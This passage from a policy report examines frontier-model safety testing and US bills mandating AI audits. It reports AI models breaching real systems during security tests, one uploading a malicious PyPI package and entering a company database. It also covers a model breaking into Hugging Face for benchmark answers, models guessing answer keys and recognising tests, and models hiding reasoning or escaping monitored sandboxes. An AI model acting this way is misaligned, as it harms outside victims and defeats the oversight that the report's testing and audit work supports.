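| 300,000 | 0.001 per cent | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | 1 |

Testers can ask a model millions of short chat questions, but they can't run millions of long tasks. In the security tests that Anthropic examined in September 2026, a single run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Three hundred runs of that length would take at least 3,000 hours of a model's time and support only the first row of the table.

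Even a very large test can miss very rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including it, but a service that handled 10 million conversations a day would produce about one a day.

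These figures assume that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. If testers put 30 questions to a model ten times each, they get 300 results, but a model that handles a question safely once will probably do so again. In the worst case they have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 10 per cent. Failures also cluster. In four runs of one security test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the test's fictional target, so the four attacks probably reflect a single weakness.

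Attackers don't choose their attempts at random. Once somebody finds a method that works, others can copy it, so a failure that was rare in testing may become common soon after release.

The testers also have to notice each failure. If the software that marks the answers misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. The AI Security Institute checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

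### Why scores mislead

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it no longer measures how good they are. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to measure, in minutes of work, the longest problems OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning. The model scored so close to the maximum that the researchers could place the answer only between 8 minutes and an hour. Their median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. If a regulator had set a limit of 30 minutes, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed it.

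Training on similar questions distorts test scores, and the direction depends on the test. Practice on published hacking exercises may make a model look more dangerous than it is, while practice on published refusal tests may make it look safer, which is the worse mistake for a body deciding on release. Training can also teach a model to guess which answer will be marked correct. Anthropic found episodes in the training of Claude Mythos 5 in which the model worked out one answer but gave another because it expected the answer key to be wrong. Guessing at the answer key accounted for 15.5 per cent of the episodes Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning.

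Weak prompting makes a model look less capable than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. But a fixed set of questions, chosen because it suited one model, understated other models' ability by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in the study. The choice of real conversations for comparison could also change the models' ranking. A body with a pass mark for biological risk would face the same problem, and an understated score could lead it to approve a dangerous model.

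#### Models that recognise a test

Li and colleagues found that the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was also that company's best at recognising tests. Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to identify which records of its own work came from tests. It classed as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of standard tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as questions written like an exam.

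A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, and a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models changed their behaviour little when the models said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

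A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. When Anthropic recreated one of its security incidents in a simulation, the models took severely harmful actions only after concluding that something about the situation was fake. They were right, so the results may overstate the harm they would do to real people.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside tester declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. The finding of "insufficient evidence" proposed for licensed auditors would suit such a case.

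Williams and colleagues propose testing a new model on real conversations that people had with an earlier one. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The method works best with private records that only developers hold, and is meant to complement stress tests for rare disasters.

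### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Testers read this reasoning for signs of deception, and developers use other AI systems to monitor it once a model is in use. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee in this way. During the institute's pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. They found many of these properties weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

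凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the study could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

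The researchers also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one without its usual safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

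A protocol that relies on written reasoning will therefore become less informative as models improve. If a model can do 40 minutes of work without writing anything down, an innocent-looking record is weak evidence that it planned nothing harmful. Testers could measure this ability in every new model and give the written record less weight as the ability grows.

They also need a right to see the model's reasoning. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks, according to the model card quoted by The Stack. OpenAI told Axios that it had not deliberately made the model write out its reasoning less often (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Whatever the cause, a testing agreement should guarantee access to the full reasoning, because summaries may be missing.

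A monitor can perform worse when it reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the record of Mythos 5's attack on outside systems, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated this as true. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the problem if the model hadn't described the harm in its reasoning. Testers should therefore judge the actions both with and without the reasoning, and investigate when the two judgements differ.

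### When a test harms outsiders

The attack by Mythos 5 was one of four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model was asked to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it with access.

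Mythos 5 did the most damage. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and called its behaviour reckless. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of the incidents and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

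Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the automated tester kept trying to provoke bad behaviour. But they suggest that the earlier audits missed a common reaction to a situation nobody had thought to test, and that repeating the old tests, however many times, would not have revealed it.

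The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the break-in, and the company found it only in August while preparing records for METR.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government tester, had similar trouble. It had deliberately given AI agents internet access for a cyber test, and in a few runs they acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered its test design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

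A private testing body would face this danger constantly, since it would run every leading developer's models, often with their safeguards removed. It would need its own safety rules, which the supervising agency should approve before the first test. Staff should confirm that the test environment is closed, tell the model which systems it may attack, and have a monitor that can stop a run. They should also check that the task can be solved. In another of the British institute's tests, a mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test system. If something goes wrong, the body should have to tell the victims and the agency promptly.

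### What one check before release misses

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, says safety depends on audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. A body that tests models only before release would do only the first of these.

Models and their instructions change after release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one OpenAI model than between that model and the next. They can't say how much of this variation came from updates and how much from changes in what people asked. Either way, a rate measured in the week before release could soon be out of date.

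Small changes before release matter too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to accept failure on impossible tasks and one without. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. An outside tester who had examined only the first version would have approved a different model from the one customers got.

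New tools let a model fail in ways it otherwise couldn't. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. A model with access to a bank account or control of a company's servers could do far more harm. Williams and colleagues tried to test tool use safely by having another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code, past responses and read-only network services, an AI judge picked the imitation as the real record 49.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6 per cent. A testing body could use this method to recheck a model when its developer adds a powerful tool.

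Some models are used long before release or are never released to the public. One of the models in Anthropic's four incidents was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, that gained access to an outside system. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered it. Developers also use such models for their own research, where sabotage could affect the next model's training or safety tests. The AI Security Institute tests for this by giving a model a half-finished task in which the earlier work shows an intention to sabotage, then checking whether the model reports and corrects the problem or continues the sabotage. For these risks, the first test should take place before a developer gives a model wide access to the developer's systems.

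### How to validate a protocol

Hassabis would make passing compulsory only after the protocol had proved effective and robust. Both terms need to be tied to specific evidence, or the developers and their supervisor could declare success whenever it suited them.

Two laboratories should be able to test the same version of a model and reach the same decision. Each should choose its own methods within a fixed budget, because two teams that follow the same script can repeat the same mistake. The work on GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning is a small encouraging example. The independent researchers' best guess was 15 to 40 minutes, and the British institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics problems alone. Laboratories are less likely to agree on a decision when a model is near the pass mark, so they should include some borderline models in the trial.

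A protocol also needs known error rates so that people can judge whether its mistakes are acceptable. Suppose that five of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100 models, it would fail about 14, only four of them dangerous, and pass one dangerous model. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of delay and the harm the missed model could do.

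Researchers can estimate how often testers miss faults by giving them models with known faults. Anthropic did something like this when it recreated an attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. This showed that the test could at least detect that kind of model, which made the production models' results much more informative. A supervising agency could include faulty models among those it sends to a private body, without saying which ones they are.

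Predictions are a more demanding check because the tester must commit to a number before release. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at data from GPT-5.4's actual use. Across several releases, their method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13.

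The actual rates were harder to predict. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and overall the method was no more accurate than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Forecasts that are checked against actual rates are still a better basis for trust than scores that nobody checks. Outside testers can use a rougher version of the method on public conversations, with an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold on OpenAI's own recent data.

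Serious incidents are too rare for this kind of counting. A testing body could calibrate its methods on common, minor failures and then review every serious incident to see whether its tests had given any warning. Such a review would have found no warning of the Anthropic incidents. The body should publish the incidents its tests missed, since readers could learn little about its accuracy from its successes alone.

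Held-out tests depend on secrecy that is difficult to keep. Axios reports that an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark, so answers must be stored where a model under test can't reach them. Developers can also see the questions if the test runs on their own servers. A testing body would have to run the model on computers it controls or forbid developers to keep records of the test, and it would need to replace questions regularly. It could also compare each model's scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty. If a model did much better on the old questions, they had probably leaked into its training.

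## June to November 2026: laws and bills that would make outside audits of AI developers mandatory

Testers can do little of this unless the developer gives them access, and no federal law requires American developers to do so. A House of Representatives discussion draft from June 2026 and the July bill based on it would require the largest companies to hire licensed private auditors and open their records. The audits would examine how a developer manages risk. Neither the draft nor the bill would let an auditor or CAISI stop a release.

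Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) on 4 June. The 269-page draft covers frontier models as well as jobs, education and research. Section 111 would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. Section 112 would require the same developers to hire an auditor.

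The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause the harm by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

### How section 112 would work

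The auditors are independent verification organisations (IVOs), a name the draft shares with California's SB 813. An audit would go through these steps:

1. An applicant sends CAISI a plan. It describes the tests and methods the applicant would use, how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem, and how it would keep up with new technology.
2. CAISI decides whether to license the applicant. It has to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models it audits.
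3. Within a year of the law's enactment, each large developer retains a licensed IVO, which audits it every six months.
4. The developer gives the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. It can set narrow security and confidentiality rules, but the IVO has to report any important limit on what it saw.
5. The IVO reports to CAISI on the developer's weaknesses and recommends corrections. State attorneys general can ask to receive the reports too.
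6. Within 30 days the developer tells CAISI how it has responded or intends to respond. It attaches the IVO's signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.

If the IVO later learned something that made an earlier finding wrong, it would have seven days to tell CAISI. CAISI could also order extra audits, for example after a serious incident.

CAISI would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO did not follow the plan or lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection. Under a literal reading of the last condition, an honest auditor could have lost its licence because a client ignored its warnings.

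Under the draft, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no fixed limit on risk, so a very useful model could pass with more risk than a less useful one, and two IVOs could easily disagree about the same model. Because the developer would choose its IVO, it would have an incentive to shop around for a lenient one, a practice that inflated credit ratings.

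The timetable was also weak. Audits could start as late as a year after enactment, and the section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, leaving time for four or five audits of each developer. The draft set no deadline for CAISI to write the licensing rules, so if CAISI was slow, developers would have been legally required to hire auditors before any had been licensed.

### What the penalties would cover

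A developer that broke section 111 would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. Section 112 would impose a separate penalty of the same size on a developer that failed to hire an IVO, refused access, did not file its response to an audit, misled CAISI in that response or failed to keep the records. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, would have to sue for the money.

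Neither penalty applies to a developer that receives a bad report and does nothing about it. The developer only has to describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any". Another clause requires CAISI to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that clause is among the rules for auditors and has no penalty.

The June draft could have held up a release in one indirect way. Section 111 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce that requirement. If a developer had promised in its framework not to release a model above some level of risk, a judge might have ordered it to keep the promise. But the developer would have written the promise itself and could revise it, as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

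A confidentiality clause might have weakened the audits further. It would stop any government from regulating a company on the basis of information that company gave CAISI. The clause covers CAISI's duties in general, which include receiving audit results, though the drafters may have had only voluntary cooperation in mind.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the same day. In early September, LegiScan's record showed no further action, and the bill was still pending in Congress in mid-October.

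The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the licensed auditors but changes much of what surrounds them:

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire one | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
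| When the duty starts | Within a year of enactment | Within a year after the first licensed IVO has room for clients |
| What the public sees | Combined findings from CAISI | A summary and a redacted copy of each report |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can suspend a model | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

The bill's revenue threshold is higher than the June draft's, so a developer earning $1 billion a year would have needed an IVO under the draft but would not need one under the bill. It would probably fall into a middle group, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies would need a yearly audit by an outside firm, which would not have to hold a licence and would check only whether the developer followed its own framework.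 The bill would bar the firm and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar fees that depend on the audit's result.

The bill also corrects the licensing rule so that an IVO keeps its licence if it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer failed to act. This gives auditors a good reason to report weaknesses in writing.

The July bill dropped some useful provisions from the June draft, including protection for employees who report violations of AI law. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, while the bill gives the new Under Secretary no budget beyond fees that cover the registration of developers. An office with few experts would struggle to judge whether an applicant's tests were good.

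FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, thinks CAISI should supply trusted test methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement, and it wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI. The bill itself provides only for licensing and enforcement. Separating the two jobs makes sense because a developer may speak more frankly to testers who cannot punish it.

#### Audits and release dates

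Neither text requires an audit when a developer releases a model. An IVO reports at least every six months, and a developer could launch several models between reports. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model, but the developer would not have to wait for the result.

The bill sets two disclosure conditions for putting a frontier model on the market. Before or at release, the developer must publish a report that includes its own risk assessments and their results. Larger developers must also have filed a statement naming their owners and contacts. The penalty for operating without that statement is $10,000 a day, a negligible amount for a company with billions in revenue.

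### Emergency orders

The most important addition to the bill in July lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who decides what to do. The Secretary can also act without an auditor's report.

The process starts with a provisional order, which can restrict a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the Commerce Department itself holds, and the Secretary must decide within another 30 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. That order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making new findings. Breaking an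 order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and people who break one deliberately could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The private auditor only advises, and a public official makes the coercive decision. This split fits the court decisions on private regulators and Kevin Frazier's recommendation in the Cato Institute essay.

The bill's limits on court review are harder to defend. A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issues a final one, except by arguing that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A provisional order can last 45 days, more than twice as long as the Claude Fable 5 shutdown in June. If the Secretary let an order expire without issuing a final one, a judge might never examine the evidence for it.

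In other respects, Anthropic would have been better off if the bill had been law in June. The government would have had to describe the danger and say what would end the restriction. It would also have needed evidence of a catastrophic risk, which the jailbreak probably did not pose.

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export-control letter on those grounds. But the procedure would not apply if officials gave a different reason, such as ordinary espionage. It would also do little to protect a developer that nominally volunteered to delay a model after a phone call from the White House.

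"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a danger that may develop slowly. If an IVO concluded that a model would make a biological attack somewhat more likely over the next two years, the Secretary might not be able to suspend the model, and the developer would not have to follow the IVO's advice. The main pressure on the developer would come from publication of the IVO's report. A developer that ignored a public warning from its own auditor would find it hard to persuade a jury later that it had taken reasonable care, and its insurers and large customers could read the report too.

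### The computing-power threshold

Both texts define a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold for the most powerful models is ten times lower. Lawmakers favor computing power as a measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, when a model's abilities are still unknown.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Training compute had become a poor guide to which models were at the frontier. Public estimates of the models' training compute had also usually been too high, so outsiders had been wrong about which models such a law would cover, and they had no way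 to check.

Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the duties apply only to frontier models, so the company could leave its other models out of its framework and release them without a public report. The Secretary could not use the emergency power on them either. Those models would also lack the bill's protection from other kinds of federal restriction, so the government could still use export controls. The FRONTIER Act would leave the law on a powerful model just under the threshold roughly where it was in June 2026.

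Only another act of Congress could correct this. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds every two years and take account of more efficient training, but can only raise them. More efficient training is a reason to lower the thresholds, because a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations. The June draft required CAISI to send Congress yearly recommendations for new definitions, but the July bill dropped that duty without replacing it.

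A threshold based on test scores would more closely reflect how dangerous a model is. President Trump's June order uses one for hacking, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, and every type of danger needs its own test. Spending is easier to measure. The FRONTIER Act already counts a developer's AI spending when it sorts companies into groups, so Congress could drop the operations threshold and cover every new general-purpose model from a company above the spending threshold. A short screening test could then identify the models that need a full assessment. This would still miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying an open one.

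### State laws and the federal override

Since 1 January 2026, California's law SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to disclose their safety practices. Anthropic said the law requires what responsible companies already did voluntarily. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* lists the law's main duties as issuing reports before releasing new models, giving notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protecting whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires safety plans and incident reports.

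It is unclear whether Illinois' SB 315 has become law. In July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office listed it among existing state statutes, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also treated it as law. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* called what seems to be the same measure a bill. It is also unclear when SB 315's audits would start.

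Massachusetts has also been considering an audit requirement. The state Senate passed a bill, which then went to a conference committee, where members of the two chambers settle their differences. Anthropic and the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project supported the bill. OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement closer to the one in Illinois.

Federal law could make much of this irrelevant. The June draft would have blocked any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but only for three years, and it left states free to regulate what happened after deployment. The FRONTIER Act covers less but would be permanent. It would stop states from imposing obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States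 could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and apply general laws such as consumer protection law.

Unlike a mandatory audit law, California's new law on voluntary verification, SB 813, would probably survive most of this, since it does not require developers to hire anyone.

The override protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the federal rules apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. A state could not fill the gap by requiring audits of powerful models below that threshold. After Kaplan's disclosure, this provision needs fixing more than any other in the bill. Congress could limit the override to developers that have federal duties for the model in question.

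### Bills that would let the government block releases

Senate discussion centred on direct government power. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that sources thought only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Democrat Amy Klobuchar was writing it with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. Days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

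A power to block unsafe models is weaker than a rule that every model needs approval. If the government only has the power to block, a model can go on sale unless officials act in time, and they must justify blocking it. An approval rule makes the developer wait until officials are satisfied, as Chinese companies do with public chatbots.

An earlier bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, came closer to the second kind. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have barred developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, but it would not have required the systems to pass. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed for a vote on their AI legislation in September 2026.

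By 29 September, the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would also make outside evaluation compulsory, but with much less government control over the evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

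To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the House texts call catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

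Hashim reports several objections. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Because the draft would also override state laws, any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress.

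The draft had some advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised its rules on company security and its treatment of the dangers of models breaking out of containment and AI automating AI research.

The proposal was still surprising from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June that Trump's order should go further and require testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) summarizes his position in its headline. Amodei's essay and the October proposal would both have the government block dangerous models, but the proposal would make this very difficult. Hashim attributes the change to how the administration treated Anthropic, which is plausible because the Fable shutdown came within days of Amodei's essay.

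Anthropic told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the promised revision.

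Anthropic's experience in June supports its argument that an independent judge is needed. But a court starting from scratch on a highly technical question could take weeks to decide, while the model stayed in use. A better compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model at once and require a judge to review the evidence within a week or two. This would keep the speed of the FRONTIER Act but remove its 45 days without ordinary judicial review.

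### Arguments over licensed auditors

Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, makes the main case for the IVO model. Congress would set one public goal, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and competing auditors would keep improving the ways to check whether developers meet it. The government could revoke the licence of any auditor whose work failed in practice. Fathom's argument about flexibility is reasonable, because a test that Congress wrote into law in 2026 could be useless by 2028, though Fathom may have a commercial interest in this market.

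Bullock's objection to Anthropic's unlicensed evaluators also applies, though less strongly, to licensed ones, because each developer would still hire its own IVO under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the market is competitive and the auditors are independent.

Lawsuits would give IVOs little extra reason to be careful. Both House texts protect a licensed IVO from almost any claim over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The protection in the June draft was adapted from a law that protects makers of emergency medicines, and it still contained a stray reference to a "covered countermeasure". Without some protection, small specialist firms could hardly risk auditing a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But Congress could protect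 auditors who make honest mistakes and still allow claims for gross negligence.

House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though one of its two authors was a Democrat. Much of the opposition concerned the three-year freeze on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Someone could support licensed auditors but still think the proposed audits are too weak and oppose freezing state laws in exchange for them.

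On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked Congress to require independent audits and not to override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would require such audits, at least for the biggest companies. It would only partly meet the request for government standards. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, while each IVO would propose its own tests and each developer its own risk thresholds.

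## July to September 2026: the plan for a FINRA-style standards body

The FRONTIER Act would have several licensed firms audit AI developers. In the summer of 2026 the White House was considering a single private body instead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body in an essay on 14 July. By late September the federal plan had stalled.

The idea predated the essay. Thomas had proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI in April, and reports that Google proposed its own version, called a "FARO", in June. Hassabis made the idea popular. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who usually opposed anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation.

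### What Hassabis proposed

The United States would set up the body as a self-regulatory organisation or a public-private partnership under federal oversight. Industry would pay most of the cost, since the body would have to hire leading researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. Hassabis said he wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

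The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority and that some should be winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He did not explain who would choose them. Instead of eminent scientists, Thomas wants people with good judgement who are used to challenging companies, because the board would approve rules and settle disputes while the staff did the technical work. Each new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. The industry would have a say over its own overseers, but the independent members could reject a candidate who seemed too friendly to developers.

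The body would choose benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class". Hassabis's plan would exempt models below those thresholds and cover all models above them, whatever their country of origin and whether or not their developers publish the weights. The body would encourage companies with frontier models to publish technical details, protect their systems from intruders, vet key employees and pay for enough safety research.

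Testers would examine a model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields, and look for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help design the early tests, and later the body would write its own held-out tests.

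If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies. Hassabis does not specify who would decide that one was necessary, how long it would last or how anyone would check that companies complied. Testers who saw models only in the last month before release would know little about what developers were still training.

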